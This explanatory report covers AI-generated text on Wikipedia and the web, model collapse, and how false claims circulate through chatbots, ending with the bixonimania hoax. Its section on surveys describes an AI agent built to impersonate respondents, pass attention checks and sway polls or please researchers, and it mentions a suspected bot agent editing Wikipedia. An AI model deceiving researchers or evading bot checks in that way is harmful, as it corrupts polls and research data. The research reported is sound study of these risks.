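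A sentence that fails verification may still be true, because a chatbot can write a correct statement from its training data and then attach a source on the same topic that does not support it. The editor who finds the mismatch still has to look for another source or delete the sentence. Wiki Education's staff spent far more time on the cleanup than they think the participants had spent writing the articles. They cut some articles down to a few safe sentences, moved others back to private drafts and proposed the worst for deletion. Other volunteers reversed several of those proposals, which suggests the articles looked acceptable to people who had not opened the sources.

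Newer models do not seem to have solved this. In September 2026 Ross told Wiki Education's audience that current models can state accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to match a particular claim to a particular source. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, had found at least one claim that failed verification in every flagged text he checked. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, told the news agency AFP in June that newer models hallucinate less but that the problem was still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

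In the second half of 2025, Wiki Education began scanning participants' edits for AI-generated text in near real time. It automatically emailed anyone whose text was flagged, and used a new training module to tell all participants never to paste a chatbot's output into Wikipedia. Staff removed flagged text from live articles and allowed it back only if someone could find each claim in its source. Of the 6,357 new editors that fall, 5% added flagged text to live articles, compared with the roughly 25% Wiki Education had expected from the earlier trend.

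The drop is encouraging, but the comparison is weak. There was no control group, and the 25% is an extrapolation from previous terms. Some participants may also have learned to disguise their text, since the emails told them what the software had caught. Wiki Education acknowledges that it can't measure how much AI text the software misses. Its mid-2026 update gives a figure for its student program alone, where the flagged share of contributions fell from a peak in spring 2025 to just above 10%. That figure includes drafts and exercises, so it does not contradict the 5%.

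### Faster deletion and a ban

Deleting a Wikipedia article normally takes about a week of notice or discussion, much longer than a chatbot needs to write one. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* describes a faster process that English Wikipedia's editors adopted in August 2025. One administrator can now delete an AI-generated article if it shows plain signs that nobody reviewed it, such as a leftover reply to the person who prompted the chatbot, or references to nonexistent works. Administrators cannot use the rule on the basis of a high AI-detector score alone.

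These criteria protect human writers from false accusations, but they are poorly suited to the problems Wiki Education's audit found. Only 7% of the articles it flagged had invented sources. An article with real references that don't support it would usually have to go through the slower process, and a volunteer would first have to read the references.

Editors went further on March 20, 2026, when they voted 44 to 2 to ban AI-written text. The previous guideline covered only new articles generated from scratch, while the new one also covers additions to existing articles (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). The policy's stated reason, quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, is that such text "often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies". Editors may still ask a language model to suggest improvements to their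 own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use AI to help with translation.

AI agents, which can carry out long tasks without supervision, made the matter more urgent. Earlier in March, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited others. Lebleu, who proposed the ban, told Adair that an agent can work around the clock and do far more damage than a person using a chatbot.

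Volunteers can't easily enforce the ban against people who hide their use of AI well. Editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), before the ban, described a double standard. Other editors quickly spotted and removed newcomers' AI-assisted edits, but praised or didn't notice those of experienced editors, who rewrote the output heavily. That may be sensible if the experienced editors also checked the facts. It also means a newcomer's first contact with Wikipedia may be a rejection, and Wikipedia needs newcomers to do the checking in later years.

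### Small editions and the Korean experiment

Wikipedia exists in over 340 languages, and many editions have only a few active editors. Machine translation lets someone add hundreds of articles to one of these small editions without speaking its language, and there may be nobody to notice the mistakes. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2025 that Kenneth Wehr, who looked after the Greenlandic edition, had asked for it to be closed because people who did not speak Greenlandic had filled it with faulty machine translations. Wikimedia's language committee agreed to close it. In such cases, the faulty articles can make up a large share of all the text online in the language.

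AI has had a better outcome on Korean Wikipedia, which has a larger community. One of its editors built WikiVault, a tool that uses a language model mainly to translate English articles into Korean. It keeps the links and citations, and users can revise the result before publishing. Song and colleagues found that only 55 editors used it in its first ten months, but it accounted for 11.1% of new articles and 27.0% of added text. These articles were longer than others and attracted more readers.

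Unlike newcomers who paste in a chatbot's answer, most WikiVault users were experienced, and the software tags every edit so others can find and check the work. Even so, users began to produce work faster than others could review it. Editors organized extra checking and eventually limited how much anyone could use the tool. The tags let them see the backlog, whereas English Wikipedia has to estimate the amount of AI text with detectors.

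WikiVault also carried over English editors' decisions about what to include and how to present it, and its translations can introduce new errors or repeat those in the English articles. The figures for output and readership do not measure the articles' accuracy. One of the study's authors belongs to Wikimedia Korea, which supported the tool's development.

### Grokipedia

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went the other way in October 2025 and launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model Grok. The next month *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared its citations with those of English Wikipedia. It used a list in which Wikipedia's editors record their verdicts on sources that they have often argued about.

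| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles that cite a blacklisted source | about 0.6% | 5.5% |

The ninefold difference in the last row overstates the contrast. Per citation, Grokipedia used blacklisted sources just under four times as often as Wikipedia, so its longer reference lists probably explain part of the gap between articles. The three categories also cover only about 16% of Wikipedia's citations and 13% of Grokipedia's, so most citations fall outside the comparison. The test favors Wikipedia because its own editors made the list, but the study found that Grokipedia also cited more sites with low quality ratings from outside sources.

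Grokipedia adapted some of its articles from Wikipedia, so the averages may hide a larger difference in the articles that Grok wrote. None of these numbers measures how often the cited pages lack the claims attributed to them, which was the main fault that Wiki Education's audit found. The numbers also describe Grokipedia in its first weeks, and both the model and the site may have improved since. Chatbots have begun to cite Grokipedia, so its sources also affect people who don't read it.

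### Fewer readers

An encyclopedia can also decline because people stop visiting it. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports that human page views across Wikipedia and its sister projects fell 8% in a year. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts them, blames chatbots and search engines that summarize its articles, according to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. The drop alone does not show that AI is the cause, since people may also be turning to video or social media.

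*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) isolates one possible cause, Google's AI Overviews, which are AI-written answers shown above the ordinary search results. Google began showing them to most American users in May 2024, but did not show them by default in Germany or France until 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe. The paper therefore compares about half a million English articles with their German or French versions from December 2023 to December 2024.

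English articles in the German comparison averaged 4,222 monthly visits each from search engines before May and 3,559 afterwards, a fall of 15.7%. Visits to the German versions, whose readers mostly had no AI Overviews, fell 10.8%, from 624 to 557. If the English articles had declined at the German rate, they would have averaged about 3,764 visits. The actual figure is 5.45% lower, which is the estimated effect of AI Overviews. The French comparison gives an estimate of 4.82%. Together, the two estimates imply about 100 million fewer monthly visits to English Wikipedia.

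The method works only if English and German traffic would otherwise have moved in parallel. They did so fairly closely from December to April, and a test using March as a false start date found no effect. But the baseline is only five months long and includes no earlier summer, so it can't rule out that American readers drop off more than German ones when schools close. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculate that the result survives if the trends would have drifted apart after May by up to 40% of the largest change seen before (35% for French), but a larger drift could erase it. A shorter comparison with Japanese articles gave a fall of 16.5%, which supports the direction of the effect but shows how much its size depends on the comparison.

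The estimate is too low for people who saw the summaries, because most English Wikipedia traffic comes from outside the United States and Google showed AI Overviews for only some searches.

Google's general position, which was not a reply to this study, is that AI Overviews help websites because people search more and follow the links in the answers. It may be right about some sites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention research in which Reddit communities gained comments and commenters after exposure to AI Overviews, which often cite Reddit. AI summaries often cite Wikipedia too, but a reader who only wanted a date of birth has no reason to click, and the links did not make up for the lost visits.

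### Fewer contributors

Losing readers would matter more if it also meant losing editors. Some readers become editors after noticing a mistake, and earlier research suggests that people contribute more when more people will read their work. So far, though, editing has held up better than reading. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) compared editing activity on English Wikipedia before and after ChatGPT's release, using edits from 2001 to July 2025. They found some short-term changes but little evidence that generative AI had altered the long-term trends.

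Those trends were already unhealthy. Editors' discussion of articles and rules has declined relative to article writing, and a shrinking group does a growing share of the governance work. That group has to write and apply the rules on AI. The study also compares parts of one website, so it is better at detecting a shift between them than a decline that affects all of them equally. Reeves takes a middle position in King's College London's *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown but challenges remain, warn researchers*, calling for AI companies to give providers such as Wikipedia more power over how others use their material.

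Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, has suffered much more. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing there in the six months after ChatGPT's release. That decline is relative to activity on similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had little access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where it was less useful at the time.

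The contrast probably comes from people's reasons for contributing. A programmer with a chatbot has little reason to post a question. Someone who writes an encyclopedia article about a beetle usually already knows the subject and wants to share it, and AI can replace reading the article more easily than it can replace that motive.

### Could shared knowledge collapse?

Two theoretical models describe how using AI could shrink what a society knows, even if the AI's answers are good. Andrew Peterson proposed the first in 2024. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes his definition of *knowledge collapse* as a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people. In the model, people can learn from the full range of human knowledge, which is costly, or from AI, which is cheaper but leaves out rare ideas. What they learn forms the public's beliefs. With a 20% discount on AI-generated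 content, those beliefs ended up 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount.

*Doom Researching* (2026) describes how the narrowing can reinforce itself when people write texts shaped by AI output and developers train new models on those texts. Peterson's result depends on the assumption that AI omits rare material. A chatbot that searches the web can find an obscure source if a user asks for it, so the assumption fits general questions better than specific ones. People in the model can also decide that unusual knowledge is worth its price, which slows or prevents the collapse.

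The second model concerns effort rather than variety. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an investor, who has to understand both how stocks differ from bonds and how much risk he or she can bear. People who study the question for themselves learn both at once, and a little of what they learn adds to general knowledge. Nobody is paid for that addition, so nobody considers it when deciding whether to study. An AI agent that gives good personal advice removes much of the reason to study, and general knowledge stops growing.

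Suppose, with invented numbers, that the quality of a decision is general knowledge multiplied by personal knowledge, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Without AI they are 0.8 and 0.5, which gives 0.40. AI advice raises personal knowledge to 0.9, and decision quality rises to 0.72. If people then study less and general knowledge gradually falls to 0.4, decision quality drops to 0.36, slightly worse than before AI, even though each person was right to take the advice at every step.

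In the full model, general knowledge eventually disappears if the AI is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply in response. Making the AI more accurate can therefore leave everyone worse off. The Stone Center concludes that governments would need a temporary moratorium on AI agents while general knowledge recovers, and then a permanent cap on the agents' accuracy. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that better ways of pooling what people know always help in the model and make collapse less likely. Wikipedia is one way of pooling knowledge.

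*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* objects that the model's result depends on how much people reduce their effort, which nobody has measured. It also rejects the model's assumption that AI can't add to general knowledge, and considers the proposed cap politically impossible. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap. In real life, older people keep knowledge and pass it on, which Robbins argues would make the system more stable.

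The objection about effort seems the most serious, and volunteer sites offer some evidence on it. Programmers quickly stopped posting once they had a substitute, much as the model requires, while Wikipedia's editors have so far mostly kept working. The people in the model learn because they need an answer, which describes Stack Overflow's users much better than Wikipedia's editors. The danger to Wikipedia is more likely to come from the growing amount of text that a small group of editors has to check.

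## How far have datasets been contaminated, and what does it do to them?

Wikipedia's editors at least look at new text, but nobody does this for the web as a whole, where people look things up every day and AI developers collect text to train language models. AI-generated answers and notes can also get into surveys and medical records, where readers have no cited sources to check.

### How much of the web has AI written?

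Three studies from 2026 estimate that between a tenth and a half of the online material they sampled was written with AI. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, sampled 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots in Common Crawl, a public web archive that AI developers often use for training. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* also draws on Common Crawl, but covers only articles and listicles. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled new websites from the Internet Archive for each month from August 2022 to May 2025. All three relied on AI-text detectors.

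| Study | What the team sampled | Share written largely or partly by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All pages in the July 2026 snapshot | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages in that snapshot dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites, first half of 2025 | about 35% |
| Graphite | New articles and listicles, early 2026 | 50% |

Most of the gap comes from what each team counted. Many pages on the web in July 2026 date from before ChatGPT, when almost nobody could have used AI to write them. If AI wrote 35% of the newer pages and almost none of the older ones, an overall share of 10% means newer pages make up a little under 30% of the total. AI's share of all pages will keep rising for years, even if its share of new pages stays the same, because new pages replace old ones.

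The two 35% figures are less comparable than they look. One averages over everything published from late 2022 to mid-2026, while the other covers new sites in a few months of 2025. Only 10% to 15% of the pages in the Pew Research Center samples carry a publication date, and Pew warns that these are not a random subset.

Graphite's figure is the highest partly because it covers articles and listicles, which companies publish to attract visitors from search engines, and these companies gain the most from cheap text. Graphite is a marketing firm that advises on search traffic. It reports that AI's share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, and suggests this is because publishers found that AI articles do badly in search results. That may be right, but the plateau could also reflect the limits of the detectors. Graphite tested them on unedited articles from three AI models. If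 more writers now revise AI drafts, the detectors may be missing a growing number of AI articles.

### Detector errors

Because detectors make mistakes in both directions, the share of pages they flag is not the true share. Suppose that AI wrote a share p of all pages, and that the detector catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest. The share it flags is then

F = s·p + f·(1 − p)

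and anyone who knows both error rates can work back to the true share:

p = (F − f) / (s − f)

The Pew team's detector, Open Pangram, flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. People must have written nearly all of those pages, so the detector's false positive rate is about 1%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that it caught 72% of fully AI-generated English texts in one standard test. With 10% of pages flagged, these rates put the true AI-generated share at about 13%.

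False alarms matter most where AI text is rare, so the formula can barely estimate its share on government sites. Bestvater and colleagues report signs of AI on 0.76% of .gov pages in 2026, or about five of 669. If the false alarm rate on such pages is 0.3%, roughly what it was in 2021 and 2022, the true share is about 0.6%. If the rate is 1%, the formula gives a share below zero. By contrast, raising the false alarm rate from 1% to 2% changes Graphite's 50% figure by only about half a point.

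*DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) cut false alarms to 0.12% of human-written sites by judging whole websites on 15 pages each. One of the sites it still got wrong hosts the Bible. The underlying detector measures how predictable a text is, and the Bible appears so often in training data that language models predict it easily. By this method, 20.9% of the sites that Common Crawl archived in the first seven months of 2026 were mostly AI-written, up from 2.0% in late 2022. For about two-thirds of the study's 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025, the top 20 results included at least one mostly AI-written site.

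An AI-text detector's error rate on a test set doesn't always carry over to the web. Visokay and colleagues adjusted one detector, Open Pangram, so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the human-written English text in a test set. On web pages from before 2022, it then flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. They estimated and corrected for such errors separately for different kinds of page, and concluded that 24% of all pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited.

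Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English-only pages is 33%, more than three times the Pew figure, although both teams used the same archive and detector. Correcting the Pew figure for missed pages closes only a small part of the gap. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text and set the detector to flag pages more readily, but neither study shows how much each difference matters. Their margin of error, less than one percentage point either way, covers uncertainty within their statistical model but not the possibility that the model is wrong. A safer estimate is that AI had a part in between a tenth and a third of English-language pages by mid-2026.

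Even a good overall estimate is little help in judging any one page. Pew Research Center also ran some of its sample through Pangram's commercial detector, and the two programs agreed on 96% of pages, mostly ones that neither flagged. If the two flagged about equal numbers, the published agreement statistics imply that each cleared more than a third of the pages that the other flagged.

The studies agree that AI text is rarer on .edu and .gov pages than on .com pages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of it on about 1% of .edu and .gov pages and 9% of .com pages, while Visokay and colleagues put the shares near 6% and 30%. Visokay and colleagues also ranked sites by how many other well-connected sites link to them. AI text appeared on 12% of pages in the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% in the least central, which consists mainly of small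 businesses, local organizations and personal sites. The two least central groups account for about four-fifths of the increase in AI text since 2021. Someone who looks up a tax rule on a government site is therefore much less likely to read AI text than the web-wide average suggests, but a developer who downloads the whole web collects it at the average rate.

Visokay and colleagues also found that the overall share of AI text has risen faster since January 2025, by 8.1 percentage points a year compared with 4.6 before. A flat share among new articles would not by itself cause this acceleration, so either AI text is spreading in other kinds of page or new pages are replacing old ones more quickly.

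### Is the web less accurate?

AI could write much of the web without making it less accurate. Dolezal and colleagues tested this by having a language model pick out up to five checkable claims from each page, then paying 50 people to check them. Months with more AI text did not have a higher share of false claims; the correlation was −0.19, which could easily be chance. Most of the Americans they surveyed believed AI was making false information more common.

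This is only weak evidence that AI text does no harm to accuracy. Each person checked five articles, so the team had at most 250 articles for 33 months, or fewer than eight a month. With so few articles, chance variation in the error rate could hide a real increase. Comparing AI-written pages with human-written ones would also have been a more direct test than comparing months.

The evidence for a loss of variety is stronger. Dolezal and colleagues converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the lists were. AI-written and AI-assisted pages scored 0.070 for similarity to one another, a third higher than the 0.053 for human-written pages. Identical texts would score 1, so even the AI-written pages were mostly about different things. Months with more AI text had less variety overall. The study found no significant loss of variety in writing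 style.

Variety matters more to someone training a model than to someone reading one page at a time, because the model learns from the whole collection. The reader may never notice that other pages resemble the one they are reading.

### The simplest case of model collapse

*Model collapse* is the loss of accuracy and variety in models trained, over successive generations, on earlier models' output. It could happen without anyone planting false text, because the web text used to train new models includes output from older ones.

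The simplest example uses a normal distribution, or bell curve, in place of a language model. We start with n numbers drawn from a bell curve with a variance of 1 (variance measures how spread out the numbers are). In each round, we fit a new curve using the sample's mean and variance, draw n new numbers from it, and discard the old ones.

The numbers in a sample lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the fitted variance tends to be a little too small. On average, it shrinks by a factor of (1 − 1/n) each time. After g generations the expected variance is

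(1 − 1/n)^g

With n = 100, each generation loses 1% of the variance on average, which leaves about 37% after 100 generations. A few runs that keep much more variance raise this average, and a typical run keeps only about 13%.

Rare values are affected most. Under the original curve, about one number in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the center. Once the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value, only about one in 1.4 million lies more than that same distance from the new center. The center also drifts, so the final curve is usually too narrow and in the wrong place.

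Statisticians normally correct the bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. The expected variance then stays at 1, but in a typical run the variance still falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 generations, while in a few runs it grows much larger. In *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis in mathematics, Ott (2025) proves that this kind of repeated fitting leads to collapse unless the sample size grows fast enough or the old data remain in use.

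Large samples slow the process. With a million numbers, the variance falls by only about 0.01% over 100 generations. But a dataset of a million documents may mention a particular fact only twice. A random sample of the same size would omit that fact about 14% of the time, and later generations could not recover it from the sample.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, after repeatedly retraining models on their own output. According to Ott, the models first lost rare patterns while their average performance looked stable, and later produced a narrow range of text, some of it nonsense. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) repeats the paper's account of three errors that build up: the sample is finite, the model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best version of the model. The bell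 curve shows only the first of these errors.

### Keeping the old data

Developers can greatly limit the damage from synthetic data by keeping their old data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing old data with adding to it in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations of models if new synthetic data replace the old. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times that of the first model.

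The reason is easiest to see when the task is to estimate an average. Suppose the first estimate has an average squared error of 1, and each new batch of data adds independent noise of the same size. With replacement, every batch adds its full noise, so the squared error after t generations is t. With accumulation, the newest batch is only 1/t of the pool, so it adds 1/t² to the squared error. The total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which approaches π²/6.

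| Generations | Squared error if new data replace old | Squared error if data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

Accumulating data prevents disaster, but the synthetic data still don't help here. A developer who stopped after the first generation would have an error of 1.

New human data reduce the damage. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) analyzes training in which a share α of each new batch is synthetic and the rest comes from the real world. If α is at most one half, the error after t rounds falls roughly as 1/t, as it would with purely human data. Above one half, it falls more slowly, as 1/t^(2(1−α)). Halving the error takes twice as many rounds with purely human data, four times as many if 75% of each batch is synthetic, and 32 times as many if 90% is. AI text still makes up less than half of all text on the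 web, though Graphite's figure for new articles is about half.

Amin and colleagues also studied a simple classification task, in which a program learns the cutoff between two classes. The usual method, choosing the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the data, can stop improving once more than half of the new labels are synthetic. Other methods keep improving at any level of contamination, but the proof does not cover how much computing they would need.

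*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (November 2026) proves that, for the bell curve, any fixed share of real data prevents collapse. Even a share that shrinks toward zero prevents it, as long as it does not shrink too fast. But the less real data there is, the more slowly the estimates approach the truth.

### Can a small share do damage?

Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024). According to Wang's summary in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026), they proved that even a small fraction of synthetic data can trigger collapse. Xie and Hu add that larger models can make collapse worse.

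The results are compatible because "collapse" means something different in each. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether the error grows without limit. In the strong version of collapse, adding more data of the same mixed quality eventually stops improving the model, though the model need not get worse.

Suppose 1% of a dataset comes from a faulty source whose values are one standard deviation too high. The average of the whole dataset is then 0.01 standard deviations too high, regardless of the dataset's size. With 100 data points, chance error is about 0.1 standard deviations, ten times as large, so nobody would notice the fault. With 10,000 points, the two errors are equal. Beyond that, more data hardly helps, because it reduces only the chance error. A small contaminated share therefore matters most to those with the most data, such as AI developers, though the remaining error may still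 be tiny.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which a model has collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. The accumulation policy fails this standard in the averaging example. Its squared error after 100 generations is 1.63, whereas with 100 batches of real data it would be 0.01.

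In all these models, the synthetic data come from a single line of language models, whereas synthetic text on the web comes from many. If different language models have different faults, the mixture might do less damage. Wang tested this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. When all the training text was synthetic, text from several models did slightly less harm than text from one, but the difference was barely significant. When half the text was real, the difference disappeared. The share of text that was synthetic mattered much more than the number of models that produced it.

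### Why have language models kept improving?

Frontier models have kept improving even though their developers deliberately train them on synthetic data. One reason is that developers add synthetic data to human text instead of replacing the human text. Common Crawl alone holds pages going back to 2008, and AI text published online now does not alter those copies.

Developers also choose what to generate. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which presents a system for producing synthetic data, cites one project on textbook-style training material and another on rephrasing web pages. A rephrased page still contains information from its human-written original, unlike text that a model generates without a source text.

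Checking a model's output before training on it also helps. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of math problems, and a checker accepts 95% of the correct solutions and 10% of the wrong ones. About 93% of the accepted solutions are then correct, so a new model trained on them learns from much more accurate solutions than the old model usually produced. The checker adds information that the old model lacked. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues argued for this kind of selection, which they called "reinforcement", in a 2024 paper.

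Programs can check code and formal proofs easily, but checking a claim about history or medicine means going back to a source. Selection can also reduce variety by removing unusual answers in favor of typical ones. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites recent work in which biased selection sped up collapse.

Dolezal and colleagues expect web contamination to mainly affect the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Later stages rely mostly on newly generated data or on feedback from an environment, such as whether a program runs.

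Models' continued improvement makes a general collapse unlikely in the near future but does not show that contamination is harmless. Better methods and more computing power could make up for a modest loss, and a model can get better on average while learning fewer rare facts. Old archives also contain nothing about recent events and discoveries. In Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, the computer scientist Dan Klein asks what future models will learn from if people stop creating knowledge independently of AI.

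### Surveys answered by AI

Contamination does more direct harm to data that are supposed to describe people. Many social scientists and pollsters pay members of online panels to fill in questionnaires, and they have long assumed that coherent answers come from a person. In a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested that assumption by building an AI agent that takes on a persona with a given background, keeps track of its earlier answers, and matches its writing to the persona's level of education. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless respondents and bots.

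People could use such agents to collect panel payments or to change a poll's result. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses, at about five cents each, would have been enough to change the leader in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election. In a poll of 1,600 people with a one-point lead, the leader is 16 people ahead, so 17 fake responses for the other candidate would reverse the order. The agent could also work out what a researcher hoped to find and give answers that supported it, which would be harder to spot than an odd poll result.

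Westwood's experiment shows what an agent can do but doesn't measure how many respondents are agents. That number is hard to find because a researcher would start counting with the kind of checks that the agent passed. Dolezal and colleagues recruited both their survey respondents and their fact-checkers through Prolific, an online panel. Nothing suggests that agents answered for these people, but the same uncertainty now applies to any study that recruits this way.

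### Medical records

*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31.5% of US hospitals were using generative AI in clinical work by 2024. If AI drafts a note that stays in a patient's record, developers may later use it to train another medical AI. This would make the data themselves worse, unlike the formulaic health papers that journals have been publishing, which misuse sound data.

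He and colleagues simulated this by training GPT-2 on real radiology reports, from a collection of 216,307, and having it write new ones. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on only the generated reports, and repeated the process for four generations. The number of different words in the reports fell from 12,078 to about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in a sample from the last generation.

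Another experiment used 9,781 chest X-rays. Each new generation of the model was trained on the same real images, but learned to describe them from the previous generation's reports. The share of reports that gave the all-clear when the image showed a serious problem rose from 13% to 40%. The real images did not prevent this, because training on the reports taught the model to ignore what the images showed.

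Some standard measures of quality would not have shown the decline. In notes on glaucoma patients, a larger model's vocabulary more than tripled over the generations, from 11,195 words to 37,456, which looks like greater variety. Much of the increase was irrelevant material, and the terms doctors use to distinguish types of glaucoma became 79% less frequent.

Two physicians also edited 100 AI-written discharge summaries until they were fit for use. They had to change 57% of the text from the first generation of the model, which was trained on real summaries, and 88% of the text from the last two generations. The 57% figure shows that the model was not very useful even before any contamination.

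The experiments tested much worse conditions than hospitals face. Each generation in the main tests learned only from synthetic text. Replacing real data this way does worst in theory, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. He and colleagues did not measure how much AI text real records contain. Some of their figures conflict. In one analysis, detection of collapsed lungs drops from 82% to 30%. In another, the last generation reports a collapsed lung in 95% of images but also classes 95% of images as normal.

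Producing more synthetic reports did not prevent the decline, but mixing in real ones slowed it, and larger shares of real reports worked better. Filtering the synthetic reports for quality also helped, but not nearly enough for text. With 25% real reports, the last generation used 93 different words with filtering and 43 without, while the run with no real reports had started from 3,611 different words.

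Doctors are supposed to correct AI-drafted notes before signing them, and each correction puts a real observation back into the record. How well this protects the data depends on how carefully doctors read the drafts, especially drafts with no abnormal findings.

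## How does false material pass between people and AI systems?

A false statement can circulate between people and AI systems. A person or a model produces it, it appears in a shared source such as a preprint server, and a search index lists it. Another model then finds and repeats it, and a person who trusts the answer cites it in a new paper, which later searches can also find.

A model can pick up a false statement through training or retrieval. In training, the model learns from text that contains the statement, which can stay in the model's parameters until the developer retrains it. In *retrieval*, a chatbot searches the web while it answers and uses the pages it finds. If someone corrects a web page, a chatbot that searches the web can find the correction within hours, but the correction doesn't change the parameters of a model that has already finished training.

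### An invented disease

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students where chatbots get their information. Osmanovic Thunström and a small team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly turns eyelids pink. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team put out two blog posts and two preprints about it. The first blog post appeared in March, and the preprints followed in late April and early May.

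Anyone who read the preprints could have seen that they were a joke. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals". It gives blue light a wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometers, which is mostly green to red, and sorts people into skin types such as Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI. The lead author's name means roughly "lying loser", and the paper lists the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation as a funder. Two references dated 2023 have "bixonimania" in their titles, although the team made up the word in 2024.

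In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania, a made-up disease, "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini said blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted it. Jedlička (2026) adds the chatbot Perplexity to the list in *Quo Vadis?*. Some of these answers responded to questions that named the disease, and others to questions about discolored eyelids. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that chatbots given only the symptoms first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after ruling out other causes and being told about long hours at a screen, so most patients would probably have heard about real conditions first.

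Osmanovic Thunström had planned the experiment around Common Crawl, the web archive that developers use to train models. But the chatbots repeated claims about the disease within weeks of the first blog post, and developers usually need months to turn new text into a released model. The first answers therefore probably came from retrieval rather than training.

In November 2024 the invented disease appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) examined 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in India. Patients with more severe discoloration spent an average of 6.6 hours at screens, compared with 3.1 for those with mild cases. One sentence in the discussion calls bixonimania an emerging form of the condition and cites the second preprint,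 so the paper uses an invented disease to explain a finding that may be real.

Jedlička writes that the researchers who repeated the claim about the disease had relied on AI output. They may have, but their reference links to the preprint, which they could also have found with an ordinary search engine. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the journal citation then made chatbots treat the disease as better established. This is plausible, but confirming it would require comparing the chatbots' answers before and after November 2024.

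*Cureus* retracted the paper on March 30, 2026, 16 months after publishing it. The retraction notice lists three irrelevant references as the reason, including one to "a fictitious disease", and notes that the authors disagree with the decision. *Nature* reported the hoax on April 7. Three days later, the server withdrew the second preprint, which had been online for nearly two years, and stated that its content was fabricated. Several chatbots then began giving corrected answers, presumably because a search for the word now led to reports of the hoax.

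### Does deliberate planting work?

Bixonimania shows that a few planted pages can change what chatbots tell people. It was an easy case, though, because the word was new and a search could find only the planted pages. A false claim about diabetes would have to compete with a vast number of accurate pages.

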